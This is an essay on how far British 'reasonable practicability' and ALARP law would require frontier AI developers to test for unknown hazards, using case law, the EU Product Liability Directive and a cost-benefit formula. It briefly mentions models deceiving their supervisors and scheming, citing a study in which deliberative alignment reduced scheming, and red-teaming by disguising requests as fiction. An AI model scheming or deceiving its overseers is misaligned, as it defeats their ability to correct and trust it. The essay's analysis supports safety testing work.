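# How much searching for hazards reasonable practicability requires of frontier AI developers

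## Reasonable practicability and the hazards nobody has found yet

Reasonable practicability is the standard in British safety law for how much a person who creates a danger must do about it. A precaution is compulsory unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Engineers and regulators often use ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", for the risk that remains once a company has taken every compulsory precaution. Statutes tend to use "so far as is reasonably practicable". In its staff guide, *ALARP "at a glance"*, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Great Britain's workplace safety regulator, treats the two phrases as interchangeable except in formal legal drafting.

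Frontier AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train general-purpose models at or near the limit of what AI can currently do. After training a model, they find out what it can do and how it tends to behave largely by testing it, because they do not design most of its abilities one by one. Some of what they find is dangerous. How much of this testing reasonable practicability would require is unsettled, because the standard developed around dangers that people could already see.

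### Hazards, risks and the ways of looking for them

A hazard is something that can cause harm, such as water on a staircase, loud noise or asbestos dust, to use HSE's examples. Risk combines how likely that harm is with how severe it would be. In an AI model, the hazard may be a capability, such as guiding an amateur through making a biological weapon, or a tendency, such as deceiving the people who supervise it. The risk depends on who can use the model and what safeguards are in place. Hazard identification means finding a system's hazards before anyone assesses their risks. The duty-holder is the person or company legally required to manage a risk, which for HSE is whoever creates the risk.

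Developers look for hazards in several ways. In red-teaming, people or other models deliberately try to make a model behave harmfully, for instance by disguising a forbidden request as fiction. In capability elicitation, testers try to bring out the most a model can do by giving it better prompts, software tools, extra training or more computing power, since a low score may result from a poor test rather than a weak model. In external testing, the testers come from outside the developer, either from a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute or from a research organisation. One reason to involve them, according to Brundage (2026), is that outsiders have no reliable way to judge whether the leading developers' safety claims are accurate. The search effort is the money, staff, computing power and weeks of calendar time that all of this takes.

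### The weighing in Edwards v National Coal Board

The classic statement of the test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1949. The facts here come from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a summary by the legal advice organisation CASCAIDr. A latent (hidden) defect caused the side of an underground roadway to fall in, killing a colliery timberman. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required the mine owner to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. The owner was liable unless it could prove that preventing the fall had not been reasonably practicable.

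Lord Justice Asquith described that proof as a computation in which the owner weighs the risk against the sacrifice in money, time and trouble. The proof succeeds only if the owner shows a gross disproportion between them, "the risk being insignificant in relation to the sacrifice". A precaution therefore remains compulsory even when the sacrifice somewhat outweighs the risk. Regulators sometimes express the disproportion required as a number, the disproportion factor. The owner must make the computation "at a point of time anterior to the accident" (quoted in a talk on ALARP, Bampton 2025).

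The Coal Board lost. More than half of the existing roads already had artificial supports, but the Board's officials had never considered whether it was practicable to support this one.

For a smaller example of the test, suppose a skylight leaks onto the stairs of an office where forty people work. Sooner or later someone will slip, and may break a wrist or worse. A roofer would mend the skylight for £300. The owner has to pay, and would still have to pay if the repair cost somewhat more than preventing the injury was judged to be worth. But the owner could refuse to spend £400,000 enclosing the entrance so that nobody walks in with wet shoes, because that would remove only a little more risk. HSE's own examples are more extreme. Spending £1 million to spare five people bruised knees is plainly disproportionate, while spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 plainly is not.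 Most real cases fall in between and call for judgement.

### What the scales leave out

The owner of that staircase knows about the water, can imagine the fall and can get a quote from the roofer. Suppose instead that one of the treads has rotted from below and nobody has lifted the carpet. The risk may be much larger than that of a wet step, but the owner doesn't know about it, and so has no risk to weigh and no reason to price a repair.

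Read literally, the test then favours developers that know less about their models' hazards. A developer that examines a new model for a month and discovers a dangerous capability pays for both the examination and the safeguards. A competitor that examines a similar model for an afternoon and finds nothing pays only for the afternoon's work, and appears to owe less despite having done less.

*Edwards* partly closes this gap, because the owner carried the burden of proof and could not discharge it when its officials had never thought about the matter. But they had missed a single defect of a familiar kind, and the owner knew roadways could fall in, since it had supported the other roads. An AI developer is in much the same position with dangers that people have already described. It may not know whether its latest model can help with a biological weapon, but it knows what to test for. It has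 no comparable prompt to look for a tendency that no one has yet imagined.

HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a since-withdrawn note for inspectors of major industrial sites, applied the duty to "reasonably foreseeable hazardous events". If neither the inspectors nor the operator could identify any further measure that looked worthwhile, the risks counted as ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable). At a chemical plant, where both teams of experts can learn from a long record of accidents, their failure to find such a measure is fair evidence that little remains to be done. For an AI model three weeks old, the same rule could treat a developer as compliant because neither it nor the inspectors knew about a hazard. The note did provide for precaution where serious harm was possible and the science uncertain, but inspectors still needed empirical evidence or a plausible causal hypothesis,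 so the provision could cover only hazards that somebody already suspected.

Another answer in law is a duty to find out, under which a court treats duty-holders as knowing what they ought to have discovered. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) proposes something similar for the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft. It says "known" risks should include whatever an organisation could know with reasonable effort, since a company could otherwise avoid the rule by not looking. The difficulty is then deciding how much searching is reasonable.

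### Searching, controlling and tolerating

Discussions of AI safety often treat three decisions as one: how much to search for hazards, how to control those found, and how much risk to tolerate once the controls are in place. A good answer to one does not answer the others.

A model is scheming when it covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. In 2025, OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research presented evidence that deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers, could cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses this result as an example of risk reduction. Deliberative alignment is a control, and whether to release a model that still schemes occasionally is a question of how much risk to tolerate. Both the control and that question depended on someone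 first building tests that caught models scheming. The two percentages cover only the scheming that those tests could provoke, so the reduction is not evidence about forms of scheming that the testers did not think to look for.

International risk management standards divide the work into stages, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows the same order of planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. The paper discusses ALARP as part of deciding which risks to accept. At that stage, ALARP sorts risks into those that nothing can justify, those that a company must reduce where it reasonably can, and those low enough to leave alone. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Such limits help a company assess hazards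 it has already identified and estimated, but they don't specify how to find those hazards.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces a passage from Microsoft's safety framework that shows how closely decisions about searching for, mitigating and tolerating risks can be linked. Microsoft monitors its most capable models for early signs of high-risk capabilities, and those signs trigger a deeper assessment. When the company identifies risks, it applies proportionate mitigations. In judging the overall risk, it also considers how much the model adds to what other available tools can already do. This is a sensible way to ration effort, but it makes every later step depend on the first, less intensive check. If a dangerous capability gives no early sign, the deeper assessment never starts, and the company never gets to decide whether to mitigate or tolerate the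 risk.

### Where the law stands

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 put reasonable practicability at the centre of British workplace law. The standard also governs major industrial hazards. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* explains that operators of the largest chemical sites must demonstrate in their required safety reports that risks are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). ONR, the nuclear regulator, notes that some legal duties are not qualified by reasonable practicability, and that a court may make the final decision on whether a duty-holder has complied. HSE is revising the ALARP guidelines it wrote for its inspectors in 2001, but does not intend to change the principles of the framework it uses to decide which risks are tolerable (HSE, 2025).

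The 1974 Act covers artificial intelligence used at work. HSE expects a risk assessment for any use of AI that affects workplace health and safety, with controls that reduce the risk so far as is reasonably practicable, and it plans to publish new guidance in 2026/27. Minutes of a January board meeting record HSE's view that duty-holders must identify the risks of AI in their workplaces as well as manage them (HSE, 2026). Identifying risks is a kind of searching, but here it falls to the employer using the system, who may have played no part in training the model and may be unable to examine it closely.

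Section 6 of the Act is more directly relevant to developers. It applies to anyone who designs, manufactures, imports or supplies an article for use at work. In a written answer of June 2018 (Parallel Parliament, *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions*), the government took the section to cover AI and machine learning software. The supplier must do whatever testing is necessary to ensure that the article is safe, and must decide for itself which tests are sufficient. On that reading, a developer that sells a model to businesses already has some duty to test it. However, the duty concerns safety at work and does not obviously cover an attack that a stranger plans using a public chatbot. The government also did not specify how much testing is required. In a later question recorded by Parallel Parliament, it was asked what tests the department had carried out on its own AI software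 under section 6, and it did not name any.

The closest recent statute is an amendment to work safety law that New South Wales, Australia, passed in February 2026. It applies the words "so far as is reasonably practicable" to "digital work systems", a term that includes artificial intelligence. According to SafeWork NSW's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026*, a business must ensure that its use of such a system does not put workers at risk. The main duties were to begin only on a later proclamation. They apply to businesses that use these systems and do not cover developers as such.

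### Proposals to borrow the standard

Engineers have already tried ALARP on machine learning in a setting where the hazards were known. Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, a paper with co-authors from HSE, tested a model that reads X-ray images of welds. Across 246 images, it passed two of 64 cracked welds and seven of 45 porous ones as sound. They used such error rates, along with the costs of inspection, repair and failure, to compare full automation with a human inspector and with a mixture of the two. The calculation works because the model can give only four answers, so the testers can list every possible error in advance. Nobody can do this for a general-purpose model, which answers any question in any words and may also operate other software.

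The proposal to use ALARP for frontier models comes from people who write about safety cases. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting, and British nuclear regulation has used the idea since the 1960s. Feakins and colleagues bring in ALARP because the severity of the risk would appear to be infinite if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Under ALARP, they argue, a developer might still deploy the model if reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

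This helps less than it first seems to, because if the harm is infinite, no finite sacrifice can be out of proportion to it, and nobody can ever be excused by weighing the two. To apply the gross disproportion test, the developer has to put some limit on the harm or fall back on qualitative judgement.

They object that safety cases for AI tend to present a system as safe because its developer cannot find anything wrong with it at release. Aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and the absence of crashes in tests is only one part of the argument for their safety. They want developers to identify hazards from the start of a project and keep a running log of them, but concede that it is currently unclear which hazardous events a developer should identify. Their scheme applies ALARP when risk is assessed, after somebody has already found the hazard.

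Ziosi and colleagues describe ALARP as an established technique without recommending it for frontier AI. Their paper sets out open problems for others to solve. They doubt that cost-benefit analysis suits decisions with this much uncertainty, and they warn that safety cases cannot rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety.

No government appears to have taken up the idea. In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, but the advocacy group ARI observed in the summer of 2026 that no law or proposal required a developer's safety practices to address the risks adequately. In Britain, where the standard originated, the government declined in September 2026 to support a bill against superintelligent AI. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government was "exploring" narrower action on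 national security risks.

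## What a developer ought to have known

A company can be legally responsible for a danger it knew nothing about. Actual knowledge is what a duty-holder has found out. Constructive knowledge is what a court treats it as knowing because reasonable effort would have revealed it. *Constructive knowledge of disability*, a note on employment law by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, gives the usual rule that courts treat an employer as knowing about a worker's disability if it could reasonably have made efforts to learn about it. The unknowable is what nobody could have discovered at the time. Some facts fall between constructive knowledge and the unknowable because somebody could have discovered them, but only by an effort that no court would call reasonable.

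Suppose a developer releases a model that can coach an amateur through growing a dangerous virus. If the company's own testers saw it do so, the company has actual knowledge. If they never tried, but a test that rival developers routinely run would have revealed the ability, the company has constructive knowledge. If finding the ability would have taken two hundred virologists a year, that search was possible in principle but is more than a court is likely to demand. If the ability depends on a prompting method that nobody had invented when the model was released, the developer ought to try that method on its next model once somebody publishes it.

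### An argument for a duty to search

The general duties in sections 2 and 3 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 protect employees and anyone else whom a business may affect. Neither section mentions searching for hazards. The argument for reading a duty to search into them has three premises:

1. The duty to reduce risk covers risks that the duty-holder could reasonably have known about, as well as those it did know about.
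2. Coming to know about a risk takes effort, because somebody has to inspect, read, ask or experiment.
3. Anyone who must deal with a risk must also take the reasonable steps without which nobody could deal with it, and finding the risk is one of those steps.

So the duty includes making a reasonable effort to know. The cases support all three premises, though some more strongly than others, and most of the cases concern knowledge that was much easier to get than knowledge of what a new model can do.

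### Risks that nobody had noticed

The main authority for extending the duty beyond known risks is the Court of Appeal's 2011 joint decision in *R v Tangerine Confectionery* and *R v Veolia*. At Tangerine's sweet factory in Poole, a worker went into a machine to clear one of its regular blockages, and the machine restarted and killed him. Veolia's case concerned an agency worker who was picking litter beside a main road, followed by a company vehicle, when a lorry hit the vehicle and drove it into him. Juries convicted both companies, which were fined £300,000 and £225,000 respectively. *Sweet tangerine* (McManus and Balysz, 2011) recounts that Tangerine argued on appeal that it could not have foreseen an employee's inexplicable decision to enter the machine without isolating it. Veolia blamed a stranger's driving.

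Both appeals failed. Lord Justice Hughes accepted that foreseeability matters when a jury decides whether there was a risk. But the jury has to consider whether injury was possible, and the prosecution need not prove that anyone could have predicted the actual accident. In the passage most relevant to searching, Hughes said that employers have a duty "to think deliberately about things which are not obvious" (quoted in The In-House Lawyer's *The future is bright, the future is Tangerine*).

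So a duty-holder has to look beyond the hazards it has already noticed. The passage gives less guidance on how much effort this requires, since a manager can think about a jammed machine in an afternoon, and Hughes did not suggest that either company should have run experiments. He also limited the duty, saying it is hard to see how avoiding an unforeseeable danger could be practicable, let alone reasonably practicable. Veal, who acted for HSE in the case, accepts in *Controlled risks* that employers need do nothing about wholly unforeseeable risks, but doubts that there are many.

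The number of foreseeable hazards depends on how broadly a court describes the risk. At Poole, the court preferred to describe it as a worker getting trapped in moving machinery, which was foreseeable, rather than as one man's unexplained choice on one shift, which was not. An AI developer should expect the same approach. Anyone in the industry could name the risk that a model will exceed its instructions while operating software, even though hardly anyone could predict the exact steps by which it might damage a customer's computer system. But a description as broad as "the model may do something harmful" would make every hazard foreseeable, so foreseeability would set no limit. A sensible minimum is a description specific enough to suggest a test or a precaution, as "trapped in moving parts" suggests isolating the machine.

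Australian law includes constructive knowledge in its definition of "reasonably practicable". Under section 18 of the Work Health and Safety Act 2011, a duty-holder must weigh the likelihood of the hazard or risk, the degree of harm, what the person "knows, or ought reasonably to know" about the risk and ways of removing it, and the availability and suitability of ways to reduce it. Cost is considered last, including whether it is grossly disproportionate to the risk. A duty-holder therefore cannot argue that it need weigh only the hazards it had identified, although the section gives no measure of how hard it should have looked. New South Wales has the same definition in its own Act, so the definition also applies to the state's new duties on digital work systems.

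### Knowledge that already existed

How much effort it takes to learn of a hazard depends on where the knowledge is. In *Allison v London Underground* (2008), an expert could have identified the hazard. The claimant, a tube driver, developed tenosynovitis, a painful inflammation around a tendon, from holding down the handle that keeps the train moving. London Underground had taken ergonomic advice on the seat, the armrest and the bending of the wrist, and it trained its drivers accordingly. But when experienced drivers suggested a grooved end to make the handle more comfortable, the company added one without consulting an expert. The claimant, who had small hands, rested her thumb against the groove, and that grip injured her.

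The trial judge considered the training adequate because it covered the risks that the company had foreseen. The Court of Appeal disagreed. Thompsons, the driver's solicitors, quote at length from the judgment of Lady Justice Smith, who held that the employer had to investigate the risks inherent in its operations, with professional advice where necessary. The employer ought to have known whatever "a suitable and sufficient risk assessment" would have revealed. Courts applying this test have to decide what a proper search would have found and treat the employer as if it had known that.

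The grooved handle has a close parallel in AI. A developer may test a model thoroughly and then add memory, a new software tool or another round of training because users have asked for it. If nobody tests the addition, the developer's assessment covers a slightly different product from the one people use.

Smith drew on *Dugmore v Swansea NHS Trust* (2002), in which an employee became allergic to latex gloves. Nobody in Britain had published a warning about the allergy, but the employer could have found literature from overseas and supplied vinyl gloves instead. She added that even this stricter statutory duty did not cover a risk the employer could not have discovered with all due care. A year later she applied the same limit in *Couzens v T McGee and Co Ltd*. A driver kept a makeshift tool in the side pocket of his cab, and it fell out and stopped him from braking. His claim failed because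 his employer did not know about the tool and could not reasonably have been expected to.

*Allison* was decided under regulations that Smith considered more demanding than the ordinary law of negligence. The UK Supreme Court's *Kennedy v Cordia (Services) LLP* (2016) brought the two standards closer together. Miss Kennedy, a home carer, slipped on an icy footpath while visiting an elderly client in December 2010. Her employer knew that carers fell on snow and ice every year, but it rated the risk as tolerable and only advised them to wear appropriate footwear. Anti-slip attachments were available at modest cost, and other employers provided them. The court endorsed Smith's approach to risk assessment and added that an employer may be negligent simply for failing to seek out knowledge of risks that are not obvious.

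That last statement went further than the facts required, because Cordia knew about the ice but had failed to discover the remedy. The statement still matters because, since a 2013 change in the law, injured workers have usually had to sue in negligence rather than for breach of safety regulations.

In each of these cases, the answer was already available from an ergonomist, a foreign article, or other employers. A developer can be expected at least to look for existing knowledge, by reading published tests of similar models and consulting specialists in fields such as virology. But often nobody knows whether a new model can do a particular thing, because nobody has tested it. The British cases leave open whether a duty-holder must produce new knowledge as well as gather what already exists.

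### Knowledge that somebody has to produce

American product liability law explicitly requires manufacturers to test their products. Clarence Borel installed asbestos insulation from 1936 until doctors diagnosed him with asbestosis in 1969. He later developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, and died before the trial. In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), the manufacturers argued that nobody could have foreseen the danger to insulation workers until about 1968. The Fifth Circuit upheld the jury's verdict against them. Dozens of articles on asbestos and its effects had appeared before 1935, and none of the companies had ever tested its product's effects on the workers who installed it.

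In the *Borel* opinion on Justia, the court held manufacturers to the knowledge and skill of an expert. They must keep up with scientific advances and test their products, doing research "commensurate with the dangers involved", and may not wait for others to report dangers. The companies were liable for failing to warn, so *Borel* directly supports a duty to discover dangers in order to tell people about them, which is separate from the question of whether to sell the product at all.

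The manufacturers in the case also relied on a study that could hardly have found the hazard. In 1945, researchers surveyed insulation workers in naval shipyards, found only three cases of asbestosis and concluded that the work was relatively safe. But 95% of the workers had been in the trade for less than ten years, and the disease usually takes ten to twenty-five years or more to appear. A developer that tests a model only in short conversations, then sells it to run unsupervised for days, would have similarly limited evidence of safety.

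In *Borel*, doctors had been writing about asbestosis for decades, but in the Arkansas Supreme Court's *Chapman Chemical Company v. Taylor, et al* (1949), as far as the evidence showed, nobody had recognised how far the product could drift. Chapman sold a new weedkiller, 2,4-D, as a dust for spraying rice from aeroplanes, and knew that it harmed broad-leaved plants such as cotton. Other agricultural dusts drifted no more than 150 feet, but this one could float for miles, and it ruined a cotton crop three-quarters of a mile away. Chapman had arranged a trial flight to show customers that a plane could spread the dust, but had not measured how far it travelled. Although the company had not been aware of the drift, the court charged it with knowledge of what proper tests would have revealed. The rice grower, who had asked a local expert and used the dust as directed, was not liable.

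*Chapman* is the closest analogy among these cases to a new AI model, because only an experiment could have revealed the missing fact. The court also expected more of the seller than of the customer, which fits the AI market, where a developer can examine a model closely and most of its customers cannot.

### Whether failing to look is itself a breach

Someone could accept everything so far and still deny that anyone has a duty to search. On this view, constructive knowledge is a rule for deciding cases after an injury. A court treats the defendant as having known of the hazard, asks what a person with that knowledge would have done, and awards damages if the defendant did less. A company that never searched would therefore have broken no rule if it never hurt anybody.

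Smith observed in *Allison* that a poor risk assessment is only ever an indirect cause of injury. A claimant in a civil case has to show that a proper assessment would probably have led to a precaution, and that the precaution would probably have prevented the harm. Thompsons' *Ergonomics and risk assessments in the Court of Appeal* describes a claim that failed on this point, *Arriva Trains Northern v Eaglen* (2008). A train driver blamed his seat for damage to his health, but the evidence did not show that an adequate assessment would have made any injury foreseeable.

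In criminal law, by contrast, a company can commit an offence under section 2 or 3 of the 1974 Act when nobody has been hurt, because the offence is exposing people to risk. Regulations made under the Act also make looking for risks a separate obligation for every employer, who must carry out a suitable and sufficient risk assessment. In *Kennedy*, the Supreme Court found that Cordia had broken this rule as well as failing to provide the equipment.

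### The designer's duty under section 6

Section 6 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* creates a similar obligation for those who make things. Every supplier has a duty to test, and subsection (2) also requires designers and manufacturers to do whatever research is necessary for "the discovery and, so far as is reasonably practicable, the elimination or minimisation" of risks.

The qualification in those words comes after "discovery", so on the natural reading cost can excuse a designer from removing a risk but not from looking for one. The only limit on the search is that the research must be necessary.

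Taken literally, this duty would never end, since one more experiment might always discover something. Two other parts of the section limit it. Testing has to be necessary for making the article safe, and the duty to make it safe extends only to what is reasonably practicable, so a test that could not lead to any worthwhile precaution is arguably unnecessary. Courts must also disregard a risk if the circumstances in which it would arise "could not reasonably be foreseen". Even with these limits, the wording is less favourable to a duty-holder than the weighing in *Edwards*. A developer that skipped a round of red-teaming could not rely on the expense alone and would have to argue that the work was unnecessary.

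Under subsection (6), nobody has to repeat testing or research that others have done, in so far as it is reasonable to rely on the results. A company that adapts another developer's model could use this to avoid repeating the original tests, but it would still have to test the effects of its own changes. A developer's reliance on an external evaluator would also have to be reasonable. Addleshaw Goddard's note describes a case in which the Court of Appeal held that an employer may not rubber-stamp an outside adviser's opinion that a worker is not disabled. By the same logic, a developer whose evaluators report no hazards should check which version of the model they had access to, and for how long.

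### Whether an AI model counts as an article

Section 53 of the Act defines an article for use at work as plant designed for use or operation by people at work, whether exclusively or not, or a component of such plant. "Plant" includes any machinery, equipment or appliance. A general-purpose model sold to businesses fits the purpose of that definition, and a government minister said in 2018 that section 6 covers AI software. But the minister's answer does not bind a court, and the Act was written with physical objects in mind. In other contexts, English judges have doubted whether software supplied without a disk counts as goods. The Act also defines supply as sale, lease, hire or hire-purchase, and a subscription to a model that customers use over the internet may be none of these.

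The research duty avoids some of these problems. It applies to whoever undertakes the design or manufacture of the article, so it does not depend on how customers get access. It also covers "any risks to health or safety" to which the design may give rise, whereas the duty to make the article safe covers only its use, cleaning and maintenance by people at work. When Parliament amended the section in 1987, it added a similar restriction to the research duty for substances but not to the one for articles. Arguably, therefore, the designer of a workplace model must also research dangers to outsiders, including an attack that somebody else plans with the model's help. A criminal court might well hesitate to accept that argument.

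Most frontier models come from the United States. An importer cannot escape the duties in section 6 by arguing that someone else controlled the article's design. If a model counts as an article and offering it in Britain counts as importing it, a British distributor could be responsible for tests that only the American developer was able to run.

Section 3 may prove more useful than section 6, since it does not mention articles. It requires a business to conduct its undertaking so that, as far as is reasonably practicable, outsiders are not exposed to risk, and running a public chatbot from Britain is an undertaking in the ordinary sense. Veolia could not avoid liability by blaming the other driver. A developer might find it equally hard to put all the blame on a malicious user, although its link to the victim would usually be looser than Veolia's link to the worker it had stationed beside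 the traffic. No court appears to have decided the point.

### Why manslaughter is different

*R v Rose* (2017) seems at first to contradict *Allison*. During a boy's routine eye test, an optometrist failed in her statutory duty to examine the back of his eyes properly. A proper examination would have revealed a swollen optic nerve, a sign of fluid building up around the brain. Treatment could have saved him, but he died five months later. A jury convicted her of gross negligence manslaughter, but the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction.

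Gross negligence manslaughter requires a breach of duty that foreseeably creates a serious and obvious risk of death. According to the Law Gazette report, the court held that an obvious risk is one that is clear at the time of the breach, not one that further investigation might have uncovered. *Rose v Regina*, a summary that quotes the judgment at length, shows that the court called the test prospective and held that judges may not consider what the defendant would have known had she done her job, because that would make the test retrospective.

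Under *Allison*, a court must ask exactly the question that *Rose* forbids, because the two areas of law have different purposes. A manslaughter conviction is for causing a death and can lead to prison, and it requires conduct so bad that compensation is not enough. Someone who has failed to look for a risk may be careless without realising that a life is at stake. The 1974 Act aims to prevent injury, and prosecutors need not prove that the defendant caused any. Safety law would achieve little if people who created a risk could comply by not examining it.

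*Rose* therefore leaves the duty to search intact. The optometrist had such a duty, and the court called her failure a serious breach that was a matter for her regulator. Applied to AI, the decision would make it hard to convict an individual who released a model without testing it, if the case rested only on what the tests would have shown. Warning signs might change that, as the court said of a patient who arrives with symptoms. For a developer, the equivalent might be an alarming result from an earlier checkpoint (a saved version of the model from partway through training).

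### How much testing satisfies the duty

American courts usually require testing in proportion to a product's dangers. They usually cite *Nicklaus v. Hughes Tool Company* (1969), in which the Eighth Circuit stated that a manufacturer must carry out tests "commensurate with the dangers involved in the intended use of the product". A crop-spraying helicopter made by Hughes had lost all engine power and crashed after 173 hours of flight. Its owner's trustee in bankruptcy blamed a missing rubber lining in a clamp, which he said had let the ignition wires fray against bare metal. Hughes had inspected and tested the helicopter several times, and had vibrated a similar bundle of wires in an unlined clamp for much longer than 173 hours without reproducing the damage, and it won the case.

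Bruce's *Avoiding product liability claims* slightly overstates the importance of that testing by treating its thoroughness as the decisive fact. The judges asked whether the lining was missing when Hughes delivered the helicopter, and the inspections mattered because they made it unlikely that anyone would have overlooked such a defect. They were good evidence because everybody knew what a properly assembled clamp looked like. A long testing record for an AI model is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, since nobody has a detailed description of a correct model to compare it with.

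Bruce is more persuasive about the rule's weakness. Testing must be proportionate to the danger, but often nobody can discover the danger until it has done harm. The only figure a manager has in advance is the cost of more testing, so the manager concludes that the company has tested enough. Bruce advises manufacturers to run some tests purely to expose possible dangers, without yet considering how to fix them.

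Courts tend to look for a particular test that the manufacturer left out. In *Sieracki v Seas Shipping Co*, one of Bruce's examples, a manufacturer had checked a ship's ten-ton boom by hanging a dead weight from it. The court found the manufacturer liable because an X-ray would have disclosed the defect, and an expert could have heard that something was wrong by tapping the metal. A developer should expect the same treatment if it relied on one kind of test when a well-known alternative would have exposed the problem.

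In a separate opinion in *Chapman* (reproduced in Cetient's *Chapman Chemical Co. v. Taylor*), one judge objected to taking this too far. The judge accepted that a manufacturer must take more precautions with a more dangerous product, but wanted to require only tests that were reasonably necessary in the circumstances. On the majority's reasoning, if 2,4-D damaged a single narrow-leaved plant somewhere in the world, the company would be liable for failing to test that plant, even if it had already tested ten thousand other species.

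This is a fair warning about AI models, since there are more possible prompts than plants, but it is a weaker defence of what Chapman did. Drift was one obvious property of a poison that the company meant to drop from aeroplanes near other people's crops, and measuring it would not have required ten thousand trials. According to the opinion, dusts had been in wide use for twenty-five years without drifting more than a few rods (about five metres each), so a jury might find it prudent to assume that the new one would do the same. Developers make a similar assumption when they expect a new model to behave like its predecessors. The assumption saves a great deal of testing, but it is least reliable for whatever the developer has changed.

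### Defects that nobody could discover

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, is stricter than any test based on reasonable effort. It applies to products, expressly including software, placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A person who suffers injury or certain other losses from a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer has a defence if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The relevant period runs from when the product went on the market until it leaves the manufacturer's control. For a model that its developer keeps updating, that could be its whole life.

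The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what the company knew. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), a case about the same defence in the older directive of 1985, the Court of Justice confirmed that the knowledge must have been accessible, so an obscure finding that had never circulated might not count. But the defence makes no allowance for cost. Suppose existing methods would have revealed a model's dangerous ability, but only after a year's work by two hundred virologists. A British court applying a reasonableness test might well excuse the developer for not doing that work, but under the directive the developer would struggle to show that nobody could have discovered the defect.

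The defence can fail when a type of danger is known, even if nobody can find the individual fault. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), the English High Court, interpreting the 1985 directive, held the supplier liable to patients who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew at the time that some donated blood carried the infection but had no test to identify which. A developer that knows its models can be manipulated into giving dangerous help could face the same objection if it pleads that it had no way to find the particular prompt that worked.

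Member states do not have to offer the defence in every case. Under the old directive, Finland and Luxembourg excluded it altogether, and Spain excluded it for food and medicines. The new directive lets countries keep such exceptions and add others for specific categories of product, if they are proportionate and serve the public interest. In a country that withheld the defence for AI, a developer would have to compensate people for harm from a defective model even if no search could have found the defect.

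## Weighing the cost of further searching against what it may find

A developer that has finished its planned tests can nearly always run more, for example by hiring another team of virologists, giving the model better tools or watching it work for longer. Each extra test is a precaution that takes money or time, so the weighing in *Edwards* applies to it as it does to a roof support. Unlike a roof support, which works as soon as it is in place, a test protects people only if the model has a hazard, the test finds it and the developer then acts on the finding. Any estimate of the test's value has to allow for the chance that one of these conditions fails.

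### The benefit of one more test

For a single class of hazard, such as help with biological weapons, the calculation needs four numbers:

- *p* is the chance that the model has the hazard and earlier tests missed it.
- *q* is the chance that the extra search finds the hazard, if it is there.
- *r* is the share of the harm that the developer can avoid once it knows.
- *H* is the harm to expect if the hazard stays unfound, after allowing for the chance that nobody ever exploits it.

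The expected benefit is *p* × *q* × *r* × *H*. If the search could expose several classes of hazard, their benefits add up. Writing *C* for the cost of the search and *D* for the disproportion factor, the developer must carry out the search unless

*C* > *D* × (sum of *p* × *q* × *r* × *H* over all classes).

The numbers in this example are all invented. Suppose *p* is 2%, *q* is 10%, *r* is 0.8 and *H* is $5 billion, which gives an expected benefit of $8 million. The search delays release by twenty business days, a plausible length for a round of outside testing, and each day costs the developer $3 million, for a total of $60 million. With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer must spend up to $80 million, so it must carry out the search. With a factor of 3, the limit is $24 million, so it may decline to search.

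The same month of testing might also catch security flaws. If this class of flaw had a *p* of 20%, a *q* of 30%, an *r* of 0.5 and an *H* of $100 million, it would add $3 million to the benefit. HSE expects duty-holders to include these additional benefits. The *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft of HSE's own checklist kept by the UK Onshore Pipeline Operators' Association (UKOPA), requires them to count every risk that a measure reduces, even if they chose the measure to prevent only one type of accident.

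A developer that finds a hazard must also pay for a remedy, but this is a weaker reason not to search than a manager might think, because the expense arises only if the hazard exists and the search finds it. In the example, the probability of that is 0.2%, so even a $500 million remedy would add only $1 million to the expected cost of searching.

The formula applies only to searching beyond established practice. HSE's published principles do not allow a cost-benefit analysis to be the sole argument that risks are ALARP, or to undermine existing standards, so a developer could not use the formula to justify skipping a test that had become routine across the industry. For new kinds of system, there may be little established practice to rely on. Rushton (2006), an HSE specialist inspector, advised pipeline operators in *The application of ALARP and Cost benefit Analysis* that novel situations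 usually need quantitative analysis.

### Dividing the search into parts

The answer can depend on how much testing the developer treats as a single decision. Suppose the first five of the twenty days would have an 8% chance of finding the hazard, and the other fifteen would add only 2%. The first five days cost $15 million and bring a benefit of $6.4 million, so the developer must run them even at a factor of 3. The remaining fifteen cost $45 million for a benefit of $1.6 million, so the developer need not run them even at a factor of 10. When all twenty days were treated as one block, they were required at a factor of 10 but not at 3.

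A developer that wanted to avoid testing could bundle a cheap, useful test with a long, unproductive programme and reject the whole package as too expensive. A regulator could make the opposite mistake and use the value of the first week of testing to justify a whole month. The fair approach is to weigh cost against benefit for the smallest piece of searching that a developer can run and price separately.

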